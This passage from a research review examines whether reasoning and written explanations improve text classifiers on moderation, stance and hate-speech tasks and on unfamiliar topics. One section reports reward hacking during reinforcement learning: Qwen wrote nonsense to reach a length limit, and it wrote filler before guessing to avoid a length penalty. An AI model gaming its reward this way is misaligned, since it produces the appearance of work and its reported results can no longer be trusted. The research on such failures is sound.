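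Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning often makes subjective judgements worse, but their results are mixed. Reasoning lowered the proprietary model's scores on three of the four tasks, by at most 0.016, and raised the two open models' scores in six of eight comparisons, sometimes by much more. The clearest harm appeared when the proprietary model judged each reply eight times and the majority label was used, which scored 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. Voting can't remove a mistake that reasoning leads the model to make nearly every time.

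They suggest that Qwen and the proprietary models apply a mathematical style of reasoning to questions that don't suit it, while Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, reasons more flexibly. Mistral and Qwen differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Without reasoning, Mistral also scored lower on every task, so it had more room to improve.

Next, the researchers trained the open models by reinforcement learning. For each text, a model wrote eight answers, and each answer received a reward of 1 if its label matched the human label and 0 otherwise. Training then made the higher-reward answers more likely. Mistral improved on all four tasks, but Qwen got worse on three. On sensitive queries, Qwen's reasoning shrank from about 300 tokens to 170 and its macro-F1 fell to 0.749, almost exactly its original score without reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". They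 argue that training favoured quick guesses because they earned as much reward as careful reasoning.

They tried three ways of keeping the reasoning long. In the table, b is the reward for a correct label, L is the answer's length in tokens, T is a target of 1,000 tokens and λ is 0.0002. The scores are for Qwen on sensitive queries.

| Reward | Average length | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | 170 | 0.749 |
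| b plus a bonus that grows with length | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| b + λ min(0, L − T) | 990 | 0.760 |
| b + λL if the label is correct and L < T, otherwise b | 980 | 0.851 |

Under the unlimited bonus, Qwen learned to write nonsense until it reached the length limit. Penalising answers shorter than the target led it to write filler and then guess. The last reward gives a correct answer 1.06 at 300 tokens and about 1.20 at 980, and gives a wrong answer zero at any length. Training with this reward also raised the title quality score from 0.519 to 0.572.

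The last reward clearly worked better than the others. This result doesn't show that reasoning beats labelling directly, because the study reports no final score for a label-only Qwen with the same amount of training. The missing score is important because Dong and colleagues mention that the model without reasoning improved faster during training. They leave the faithfulness of the longer reasoning to future work.

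In their last experiment, the researchers had the proprietary model reason and answer as each of 1,500 invented people. On one of the two sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. The researchers attributed the spread to reasoning style. But they had told the model to give labels consistent with each persona's worldview, so the personas also changed the standard of judgement. The best of 1,500 scores will also be partly due to luck. The researchers don't specify which sensitivity task they used, so it's unclear whether the best persona improved on the plain prompt. Its score would beat the plain prompt's on replies but fall well short of it on queries.

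For contested text, the spread of labels is still informative. Personas like annotators A and C can both reason competently about the invented post and label it differently, and the label that counts as accurate is the one most annotators chose.

### Reasons as a separate training task

*Reasoner Outperforms* (Yuan, Xi and Singh, 2024), a study of stance detection, found that reasons could improve labels if the model didn't have to write the reasons first. The study used 4,163 tweets about topics such as abortion and Hillary Clinton. GPT-3.5 wrote a reason for each correct label. The researchers used three methods to train small T5 models and FlanT5 models, which have extra training in following instructions. The score is the average F1 for "favor" and "against".

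| Model | Parameters | Labels only | Reason, then label | Separate tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 small | 80 million | 60.81 | 50.05 | 64.66 |
| T5 base | 250 million | 65.54 | 58.46 | 67.40 |
| T5 large | 780 million | 68.46 | 64.47 | 76.79 |
| FlanT5 small | 80 million | 66.30 | 54.13 | 66.80 |
| FlanT5 base | 250 million | 73.56 | 60.89 | 74.53 |
| FlanT5 large | 780 million | 78.76 | 72.29 | 79.72 |

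Writing the reason first lowered scores by 4 to 13 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to poor reasoning, because with only about 3,000 training examples, small models often wrote a bad reason and then a label that matched it. Because the reasons were long, the label may also have contributed too little to the training loss.

With separate tasks, the model never receives its own reason when it labels a tweet, so a bad reason can't lead to a wrong label. T5 large gained 8.3 points, far more than the variation between runs. The gains for FlanT5 are all below one point. Yuan and colleagues tried a range of weights for the two tasks and report the best result, which could account for gains that small. Perhaps FlanT5 gained less because its extra training had already taught it some of what the reasons teach.

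This result doesn't conflict with LeanGuard. Na's reasoning models also wrote their reasons first, and Na didn't test reasons as a separate task.

### Predicting how annotators split

Reasoning might also help a model recognise that a post is disputed. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict the share of annotators who would choose a label. They scored each prediction by its distance from the true share:

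error = average of |p − p̂|

Here p is the true share and p̂ is the predicted share. Two of three annotators voted "hateful" on the invented post, so a model that predicts 0.95 has an error of 0.28.

The researchers compared ordinary chat models, with and without chain of thought, with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models had been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with one right answer, such as mathematics. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. The table gives average errors on hate speech for models from 8 to 671 billion parameters, which were given no labelled examples, and for DeBERTa, a small encoder trained on thousands of annotated posts.

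| Model | Random posts | Highly disputed posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat models, no reasoning | 0.229 | 0.233 |
| Chat models, chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Reasoning models | 0.177 | 0.222 |
| DeBERTa, trained on annotators' votes | 0.115 | 0.256 |

The reasoning models had the lowest error of the three prompted groups on random posts, which mostly have clear majorities, but chat models with chain of thought did better than the reasoning models on disputed posts. The pattern on disputed texts was stronger across all five datasets, where reasoning models beat chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Chain of thought improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

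None of these systems predicted the disputed posts well. Ni and colleagues had chosen posts on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so predicting an even split every time would give an error of at most 0.17, lower than every figure in the right-hand column. The same prediction would do badly on ordinary posts.

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read examples on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the annotation guideline and treated it as something everyone would apply the same way, while the chat model's response covered how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suspect that the cause is R1's training rather than reasoning itself, which is consistent with the gains from chain of thought in chat models.

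A developer who wants to know whether a post is disputed should ask the model directly for the expected split. On disputed texts, asking directly was more accurate in 98% of comparisons than sampling ten labels and counting them.

### Which tasks and models gain from reasoning

Tasks with many closely related labels seem to gain the most from reasoning. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The table shows the average change in F1 from switching reasoning on, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with the number of examples that worked best for each mode.

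| Task | Labels | Change with no examples | Change with the best number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews | 5 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions | 27 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Huang and Wang also report much larger losses on film reviews, up to 19.9 points. But that figure compares two models that were trained differently, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the gap disappeared when both received examples. Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off is fairer, and it shows little harm on film reviews.

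In the outputs they examined, reasoning about a clearly positive review sometimes focused so much on a minor complaint that the label flipped. In emotion classification, the same attention to detail helped separate disappointment from sadness. The three datasets differ in more than the number of labels, but the explanation makes sense. Hate speech falls in between because it has few labels, but the line between "hateful" and "offensive" is often fine.

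Rare labels may benefit as well. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a benchmark for Persian hate speech, compared reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3 with their ordinary versions on more detailed labels. The reasoning versions had higher macro-F1, but micro-F1 changed only modestly. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions and so depends mostly on common labels, which suggests that the improvement was probably concentrated in the rarer ones. The paired versions also differ in training, so reasoning at run time may not account for all of the improvement.

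The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) makes the strongest claim for reasoning on implicit hate. To interpret its example, "He's one of those people", a model may need to work out which group the speaker means and what the remark implies. Reasoning could well help with such inferences, but it should help less when a model already recognises the implication in one pass, as a capable model probably would with the invented post.

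*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested models that work from instructions alone on tasks including sentiment, sarcasm and news topics. Large models typically gained 1–3% from chain of thought. More elaborate methods, in which the model explores several branches of reasoning, often did no better than direct labelling and sometimes did worse, especially with small models. Many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct labelling.

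Training examples can teach a model where a particular set of annotators drew the line between labels, which reasoning can't supply. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with training on labels. On the political leaning of news articles, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.416 with guided step-by-step reasoning and 0.781 after training on labels alone. That gap mostly reflects the 17,403 training articles, not a fault in reasoning. A closer comparison is between step-by-step reasoning and a codebook, a prompt that sets out written rules and examples. On strongly partisan articles, the same model scored 0.792 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.810 with a codebook.

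Examples in a prompt may not be enough to shift a model's own standard. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) gave six models examples of texts labelled for emotions and moral values, with reasons written by experts. Adding the reasons substantially helped only the smallest model. They then scrambled the examples so that the texts, reasons and labels no longer matched. With the proper examples, the larger models' predictions were closer to their predictions with the scrambled ones than to the correct labels. These models were evidently relying on their existing ideas about anger or loyalty. Human judges still found 95% of GPT-4o's reasons about emotions reasonable, although the models often missed sarcasm.

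## Labels and explanations on topics absent from training

A moderation classifier has to label posts about elections, scandals and wars that happened after developers collected its training data. Its scores on familiar topics poorly predict how well it will label these posts, because it can learn which words go with a label in one debate without learning what the label means.

### How a topic word becomes a shortcut

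Suppose a developer trains a stance classifier on posts about stricter gun laws, and 75 of the posts contain the word "gun". Opponents of the laws wrote 60 of those, because they tend to write about their guns, while supporters tend to write about shootings and safety. If the classifier used only this word, it would minimize cross-entropy by giving "against" a probability of 60/75, or 0.8, for posts containing it. On new posts from the same debate that contain "gun", it would be correct about 80% of the time.

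The classifier then receives a post about a new proposal, metal detectors at school entrances:

> One gun is all it takes. Put the detectors in.

The writer supports the proposal, but the classifier labels the post "against". The word hardly appears in a debate about school uniforms, so the shortcut doesn't help there either.

A faithful highlight on "gun" would show the developer what went wrong. Training on written reasons might also help by teaching the model how an argument relates to its target, which carries over to a new debate better than vocabulary does. But those reasons also come from the old debate, so the model could learn stock phrases from them and explain its label for the new post with "The writer defends gun owners".

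### Holding out whole topics

A random split of the data puts posts from every topic into both the training set and the test set, so it can't expose the shortcut. Leave-one-topic-out testing can:

1. Remove every post about one topic from the training data.
2. Train a new classifier on the rest.
3. Test it on the topic removed.
4. Repeat for each topic and average the scores.

When there are many topics, researchers often remove several at once to save time. They also must not use the removed topics to make decisions such as when to stop training, or they will be tuning the classifier to those topics.

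Researchers use the word "generalisation" for several kinds of unfamiliar test, and a good result on one says little about the others.

| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | The task, the labels and usually the type of text | Train on gun laws and taxes, test on school uniforms |
| Dataset | The task | Train on news articles, test on podcast descriptions |
| Task | Little beyond the language and the format | Train on sentiment, test on stance |
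| Policy | The job of checking a text against written rules | Train on rules about harassment, test on a new rule about medical advice |

A new dataset often changes the topics, style and labelling rules at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a fall in accuracy.

### Label-only classifiers on unfamiliar texts

A classifier that gives no reasons can do well on unseen topics. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built one in *Factual Yet One-Sided* to stop chatbots from relying on documents that all take the same side of a controversy. They started with a RoBERTa model already trained on natural language inference, then trained it further on 1,898 documents about 42 topics, plus a paraphrase of each. They split the topics into six groups of seven and tested each group with a classifier trained on the other five. Macro-F1 on the held-out topics was 0.889.

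The neutral documents raised that average. Their F1 was 0.973, compared with 0.856 for supporting documents and 0.848 for opposing ones, so about 0.85 is a fairer figure for telling one side from the other. The neutral documents came from Wikipedia, and the classifier may partly have recognised an encyclopedia's style, although the paraphrases should have made this harder because they put documents that took sides into that style too. The score also doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier lost by changing topic, which would require a matching score on familiar topics.

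Yang and colleagues describe two errors in which the classifier seems to have used another shortcut, treating harsh words as a sign of opposition. Both documents supported electronic voting machines by harshly attacking online voting, but the classifier labelled both as opposing the machines. Harsh words often do indicate opposition, whatever the topic, so this rule can also work on new topics. Testing on held-out topics therefore won't reveal it as it would reveal the gun rule.

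Performance falls further when classifiers are tested on a new dataset. For *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) collected 12 American datasets of texts labelled left, centre or right, some without a centre label. They trained some classifiers on a single dataset and others on all but one of ten datasets, after setting aside two that overlapped heavily with another. The table gives average F1 scores. The single-dataset columns cover only classifiers trained with all three labels, for which random guessing would score about 33.

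| Base model | One dataset: same dataset | One dataset: other datasets | All but one: familiar datasets | All but one: dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 | 75.9 | 49.4 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 | 79.7 | 52.1 |
| DeBERTa | 73.5 | 38.9 | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 | 83.2 | 60.8 |

Classifiers trained on one dataset did barely better than guessing on other datasets, except for POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with extra pre-training on political news. Training on many datasets seems to help considerably, although the two halves of the table cover different mixtures of datasets. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because Volf and Simko used texts from the left-out dataset to choose the best version of each classifier.

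The podcast dataset probably contains a shortcut. BERT trained on 2,000 examples from it scored 99.5 on podcast descriptions but averaged 43.4 on other datasets. Each podcast has a single leaning, so a classifier that recognises the show's name or usual introduction can label a description correctly without using its political content.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain every low score, though. A tuned version of POLITICS scored 42.9 on the news dataset Qbias when Qbias was left out of training, and only 51.0 when it was included. The meaning of the labels also varies between datasets. In some, "left" comes from a media-rating company's assessment of the whole news outlet. In another, it reflects the party of the politician who wrote the tweet, and in two more, GPT-4 wrote the text to fit the label.

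### Training on reasons, then changing the task

Unlike those two studies, Shi and colleagues, who introduced the Align method of separate losses, trained on reasons, and did so on a large scale. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 language-understanding tasks and had Tencent's commercial model Hunyuan-turbo write 252,507 reasons. They used these reasons to train Qwen1.5 chat models from 2024.

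The researchers first trained and tested each model on the same task. The table gives scores for stance detection and the average over five tasks. During testing, the models trained to reason before giving a label did so, and the others gave only a label.

| Training method | Stance: 0.5B | Stance: 7B | Stance: 32B | Average: 0.5B | Average: 7B | Average: 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
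| Labels only | 83.2 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason, then label | 73.9 | 89.3 | 94.3 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then reason | 78.8 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, shared loss | 82.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, separate losses | 86.1 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Reason-first training scored lower than label-only training at every model size. On stance, the gap was 9.3 points for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest. Training with separate losses gave the best result in every column, but its gain over label-only training was less than a point for all but the smallest model.

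To find out why reasoning hurt, the researchers had annotators examine 200 errors on each of two tasks, one of them stance. In every case, a 7B model trained with separate losses was wrong when it reasoned and right when it gave the label directly. Most of the errors came from misreading some part of the text, and few from bad logic. Shi and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes the model through the whole text when one key passage would settle the label, which gives a model that reads poorly more chances to make a mistake. Before any of this training, however, reasoning raised the 32B model's stance score from 83.3 to 88.9.

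For the unseen tasks, each model trained on every task except the one it was tested on, either with labels alone or with separate losses for labels and reasons. During testing, the model gave only a label. The averages here cover four tasks.

| Model | Stance: no extra training | Stance: labels | Stance: labels and reasons | Average: no extra training | Average: labels | Average: labels and reasons |
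| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 30.3 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| 1.8B | 46.7 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7B | 71.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

Reasons helped in all 12 combinations of task and model size. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain, because the researchers ran each combination only once. The average benefit shrank from about 8 points for the smallest model to about 1 for the 7B model. Labels from other tasks produced most of the improvement, and they alone accounted for 15.5 points of the 7B model's 17.9-point gain on stance. The 7B model also beat a 72B model on stance (89.4 to 89.2), a result the researchers emphasize, but the 72B model had received no extra training.

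We can't tell from these results whether reasons protect against topic shortcuts. The researchers removed the stance task from training, but the subjects people take stances on could still appear in the sentiment or topic datasets. They also didn't test reason-first training on unseen tasks.

Shi and colleagues report that training on reasons also improved "interpretability", which they judge partly by faithfulness. They call a rationale faithful if it accurately reflects the text and the final label, and justifies the label only from the evidence provided. An appendix adds that it should reflect the model's decision process, but human annotators compared the explanations, so the result shows only whether an explanation was a fair reading of the text. By that standard, the 7B model wrote reasons about as good as Hunyuan's on tasks the 7B model had not trained on.

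The way the researchers made the training reasons is another cause for doubt, because Hunyuan saw the correct label before writing each one. When given a wrong label in a trial, it wrote a reason supporting that label too. The reason stated that two questions about the meaning of "lily" were equivalent, then concluded that they didn't match. Annotators also rewrote reasons containing phrases such as "supports the given label" so that the reasoning would appear to lead to the label. The training reasons therefore don't show how Hunyuan would have chosen a label itself.

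### Explanations made of random words

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, tested whether any improvement in labels on unfamiliar texts after training on reasons comes from what the reasons mean. They did this by replacing the reasons with random words.

They trained Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, to rate how natural, complete and on-topic the replies in a conversation were. They used 10,000 conversations from each of six datasets, ranging from chatbot conversations to film dialogue, and trained with and without explanations of the ratings. They then tested each model's naturalness ratings on all six datasets using mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and reference ratings.

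Explanations reduced the error in 27 of the 30 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset. The paper mentions only one of the three exceptions. On average across the published figures, explanations cut the error by about 15% when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on and by about 23% when they were tested on a different one. Two of the six datasets contain the preferred and rejected versions of the same conversations, so a model trained on one is hardly seeing new material in the other. But the models trained on film dialogue and shopping questions improved a lot on other datasets.

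For the control, Shah and colleagues mixed the six datasets and trained new models with different kinds of nonsense in place of the explanations:

- **Dictionary words:** any words at all.
- **Shuffled words:** words taken from all the real explanations, ignoring very common ones such as "the".
- **Associated words:** the same, but only from explanations of conversations with the same rating.

Real explanations worked best, but shuffled and associated words also beat training on ratings alone. Dictionary words helped on only some test sets. Averaged over the seven test sets, including one rated by people, associated words produced roughly half the improvement that real explanations did, and dictionary words produced about a fifth.

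A bag of words drawn from explanations of low ratings will contain terms like "robotic" and "repetitive", so the associated words could teach the model what low-rated replies have in common. The shuffled words carry no information about the particular conversation's rating, so their benefit must come from something else. Shah and colleagues suggest regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from memorising its examples. This fits their finding that models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while models trained with explanations did not.

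Training on explanations can help a model label unfamiliar texts without teaching it to reason as the explanations do. Their content still matters, since no kind of random words worked as well as the real explanations. But the text need not explain why a particular conversation got its rating. Explanations of how confident the rater was helped about as much as explanations of the rating itself, and the first 25 to 50 words were enough for most of the gain. A useful further control would be to train on fluent explanations copied from other conversations with the same rating. If those worked as well as the real ones, the models would have been learning general descriptions of good and bad replies.

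These gains seem to conflict with Shi and colleagues' results, in which models that wrote the label and then the reason did worse than models that wrote only the label. The studies differ in task, language and base model, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain. Perhaps adding a reason helps when a model would otherwise memorise its labels and hurts when it has not yet learned them.

The reference ratings are another limitation. Three language models each produced ratings using four prompts, and the researchers averaged the twelve scores. One of the three was a later version of the model being trained. A lower error on these datasets therefore means closer imitation of those three models, and an explanation contains more of their biases to imitate than a number does. On a disputed post, a model trained this way could get better scores by favoring the same side as the three models.

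On the 500 conversations with human ratings, explanations lowered the error for every training dataset, which suggests that the benefit goes beyond imitation. However, the researchers had kept only conversations on which two experts agreed exactly on all three qualities, which excluded the disputed cases.

### Reasoning about unseen policies

Reasons may be more useful at run time when the rules are new. If a platform bans medical advice this week, its classifier has to apply a policy that no training example illustrates. Na's finding that reasoning added nothing came from familiar moderation data, so it may not hold for new rules.

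In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a filter that takes a message and a list of policies in ordinary language, and decides whether the message violates each one. The filter can reason about every policy, none, or only those it classes as difficult. The researchers set aside 20 categories of message before generating any policies, so the test involves unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar rules. The table gives results for a version built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from 2026.

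| Reasoning | F1 on unseen policies | Average F1 on five standard safety tests | Tokens written | Seconds per message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 86.6 | 89.8 | 116 | 2.6 |
| On | 88.2 | 90.0 | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| Model decides | 88.2 | 90.8 | 669 | 7.5 |

Reasoning added 1.6 points on unseen policies and only 0.2 on the standard tests. The comparison is fair because all three rows use the same trained model. However, reasoning does not always help. DynaGuard, an earlier filter that also accepts new policies, scored 79.6 on the same unseen policies without reasoning and 79.4 with it.

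Almost all of the benefit came from difficult cases, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues identified by how often three other models disagreed about the verdict. At two earlier stages of training, turning reasoning on raised the Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points on difficult cases and made little difference on easy ones. Contested posts would mostly be difficult cases, so this is the most encouraging result for reasoning about contested text on topics absent from training.

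The training method also shows how reasoning affected individual labels. Whenever the model chose to reason, the researchers had it label the same case again without reasoning. They rewarded it most when reasoning had corrected a wrong label and penalised it most when reasoning had made a correct label wrong. By the end of training, reasoning changed about 23% of the labels it was used on from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. Some of those changes may be chance variation between two runs, but the label changed far more often than the 5% rate Na measured by repeating the reasoning.

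The test somewhat favours reasoning. The researchers used language models to generate the test policies, the reference reasoning and the correct verdicts, following the same process that produced the training data. A filter that writes the same kind of reasoning may reach the same verdicts partly because of this shared process. Human annotators checked the quality of the verdicts, but where good models disagree, the "correct" answer is still just the one that this process produced. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say the next test should use policies from real deployments.

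### Stance from ranked phrases

Another approach to unseen topics computes the label from reasons. Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella (2025), in *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, describe a system called IRIS, which works in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B extracts every phrase in the post that could support a stance towards the target. It also writes a short description of the post's tone, covering qualities such as empathy and absolutist language.
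2. A ranking model compares each phrase with three collections of other posts, one for each stance. IRIS keeps a phrase if its score for one stance is clearly higher than for the other two.
3. IRIS selects up to three varied phrases, combines each with the description of tone, and predicts a stance from each combination.
4. The majority decides. If there is no majority, the label is "neutral".

For example, "I own two guns, but this law is overdue and sensible" might yield the phrases "own two guns", "overdue" and "sensible". The word "guns" could still push the first phrase's vote towards "against", but the votes from the other two phrases would outweigh it.

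The main test was VAST, a set of comments from a newspaper's debate pages with 600 test topics absent from training. IRIS scored a macro-F1 of 85.6 when trained on half of the available data and 78.7 when trained on a tenth. The best earlier system scored 81.4, and Llama 3.1 trained to output the label directly scored 72.8. Neutral texts were the easiest to classify, as they were for Yang and colleagues' classifier, with an F1 of 93.5 compared with about 82 for texts on each side.

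Most of that performance came from extracting and ranking the phrases, which scored 79.4 without the later steps. Selecting varied phrases raised the score to 83.1, and adding the description of tone and the final vote raised it to 85.6. Upadhyaya and colleagues didn't test the final classifier on full posts without phrases, so we can't tell from the comparison with other systems how much the phrases contributed. The ranking step also uses extra labelled data, because it relies on posts that people had already sorted by stance, although IRIS never receives those labels directly.

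IRIS transferred less well when the form of the target changed. On a dataset of tweets, a version trained on short targets such as "prices" scored 67.3 on targets phrased as full claims, while a simpler label-only model scored 81.5.

The phrases affect the label, since IRIS predicts from them. But IRIS also uses a description of tone, which comes from a model given the entire post and may reveal the stance by itself. Upadhyaya and colleagues report scores for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and faithfulness, but these are ratings from 1 to 5 by three master's students. The phrases' faithfulness score of 4.36 therefore measures only their plausibility.

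### Faithfulness scores can rise on unfamiliar texts

Deletion scores are harder to interpret on unfamiliar texts. In 2022, Chrysostomou and Aletras tested BERT classifiers of film, restaurant and product reviews on kinds of review that were new to them. In many cases the scores went up, although the researchers had expected the highlights to become less faithful.

The table shows one example, a classifier trained on reviews from Yelp, a site best known for restaurant reviews. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains full film reviews. The highlights come from attention weights multiplied by their gradients. Chrysostomou and Aletras reversed the sufficiency score, so higher is better for both measures.

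| Test texts | Sufficiency: highlights | Sufficiency: random words | Comprehensiveness: highlights | Comprehensiveness: random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

On SST, the highlights' advantage over random words fell from 0.09 to 0.04, even though their sufficiency score rose from 0.32 to 0.45, because the score for random words rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41. The scores depend on how a classifier reacts to losing any words, which changes with the length and style of the text. The authors therefore call such increases misleading and recommend always reporting a random baseline and using the gap above it as the measure of faithfulness.

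By that measure, some of the increases were real. On IMDB, the highlights' advantage over random words grew for both scores. Other ways of finding highlights did not beat random words. When a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments labelled reviews of groceries, highlights from plain attention weights scored 0.22 for comprehensiveness, while random words scored 0.27. A developer who looked only at the highlights' scores might have trusted explanations that were worse than random words.

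Plausibility, by contrast, seems to fall on unfamiliar texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite earlier studies, including Kumar and Talukdar's, in which people found written explanations worse on such texts. A developer could therefore see human ratings fall and deletion scores rise for the same classifier, and neither change would show whether its explanations had become less faithful.

The same study tested two select-then-predict designs, FRESH and one that trains the selector and predictor together. Both were about as accurate on unfamiliar reviews as models trained on full texts. These were an early generation of models, though, and the task was sentiment classification, where words like "dull" mean much the same in every kind of review. In stance detection, the selector could pass on only the word "gun" from the post about metal detectors, and the predictor would still label the post "against".

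## The trade-off between explanation quality and generalisation

People who warn of a trade-off between explanation quality and generalisation may mean one of three things. Training a classifier to rely on the words people highlight may make its labels less accurate. Training a language model on labels alone may make it worse at explaining them. A model that learns to explain its labels on some topics may explain them badly on others. These claims need separate evidence because they concern different kinds of training and often different measures of explanation quality.

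### Do plausible highlights cost accuracy?

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers with two losses. One is ordinary cross-entropy on the full text. The other compares the human highlight with random sets of words from the same text:

L_highlight = −log [exp(s(human highlight)) / Σ_j exp(s(fragment j))]

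Here s is the classifier's score for the correct label when it receives only that fragment. The sum covers the human highlight and, in most of their experiments, two random fragments. Suppose "refugee families" is the human highlight in the invented post and has a score of 2 for "hateful", while two random fragments have scores of 1 and 0. The loss is 0.41, and raising the first score to 3 lowers it to 0.17. The total loss is

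L = w₁ L_label + w₂ L_highlight, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Different weights produce different classifiers, and the researchers looked for the ones on the Pareto frontier. A classifier is on the frontier if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose classifier A is 85% accurate and scores 0.80 for matching human highlights, B has 84% and 0.82, and C has 83% and 0.81. C is off the frontier because B beats it on both measures. A and B are on it, and choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a better match.

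Resck and colleagues used an algorithm that picks the weights to spread the resulting models, 30 in the main experiment, along the frontier of the two training losses. To keep the search manageable, they usually trained only the last layer of each language model. They chose one classifier per dataset by hand and compared it with the version trained on labels alone. The table gives the changes on HateXplain. Plausibility is the area under a precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 if LIME ranks every word that people highlighted above every other word. The sign of sufficiency is reversed, so higher is better in every column.

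| Classifier | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| BERT-Large | −0.73 | +2.51 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

The three language models lost less than a point of accuracy, while the simple classifier based on word frequencies lost far more. DistilBERT's gain in plausibility looks small partly because about half of the posts already had a perfect match. On the rest, the gain was 3.3 points.

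Some conflict between the training losses is unavoidable. Training on cross-entropy alone already minimises it, so adding another loss can't lower it further. Accuracy on new texts can still improve, however, and on film reviews and sentiment in tweets it rose in five of six comparisons, by up to 0.56 points. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the classifiers by their test scores. They also removed HateXplain's "offensive" posts from the main experiment, so it didn't test the distinction between hateful and offensive posts, on which annotators often disagree.

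Resck and colleagues tested their DistilBERT classifiers out of distribution by training them on HateXplain and running them on HatEval, a set of tweets containing hate speech against immigrants and women. The chosen classifier, which had lost 0.8 points on HateXplain, gained 0.47 on HatEval. Another classifier on the frontier lost 3.64 points on HateXplain and gained 1.32 on HatEval. In both cases, more plausible highlights came with lower accuracy on familiar posts and slightly higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones. But HateXplain probably also contains posts about immigrants and women, so HatEval tests generalisation to a new dataset, not to a new topic. The researchers also measured plausibility and faithfulness only on HateXplain.

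The large gains in sufficiency are less impressive than they look, because the highlight loss trains a classifier to predict a label from a few highlighted words, and sufficiency measures almost the same thing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued against pursuing plausibility, because an explainer designed to convince people may give false reasons for decisions. Resck and colleagues reply that they leave the explainer alone and change what the classifier relies on, so that faithful highlights become more plausible. That is a fair answer, but the classifier can still rely on the wrong words. If annotators highlight "refugee families", the loss trains the classifier to treat those two words as hateful, and a plausible highlight may then come from something close to the keyword classifier.

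Training on expert highlights didn't consistently harm Chen, Zhang and colleagues' news-bias detectors either. One detector became more accurate and its explanations more plausible, while the other three got slightly worse on both measures.

### Exchanging explanations between models

*SMARTER*, the 2025 study of toxicity explanations, ran a related test with written reasons on Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of T5. Each model first learned from 128 posts per label, with reasons. It then went through preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Here, the model's own reason for the correct label was preferred over its reason for a wrong label.

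Fourteen crowd workers compared the two models' reasons for 342 HateXplain posts. They preferred Llama's for 73 of the 98 normal posts and were almost evenly split on hateful and offensive ones. The researchers then trained each model on the other's reasons for another 128 posts per label. The table gives macro-F1, and its last column shows each model's score after learning from 256 posts per label without exchanging reasons.

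| Model | Dataset | Before the exchange | After training on the other's reasons | 256 posts, no exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | HateXplain | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| T5 | Latent Hate | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Implicit Hate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
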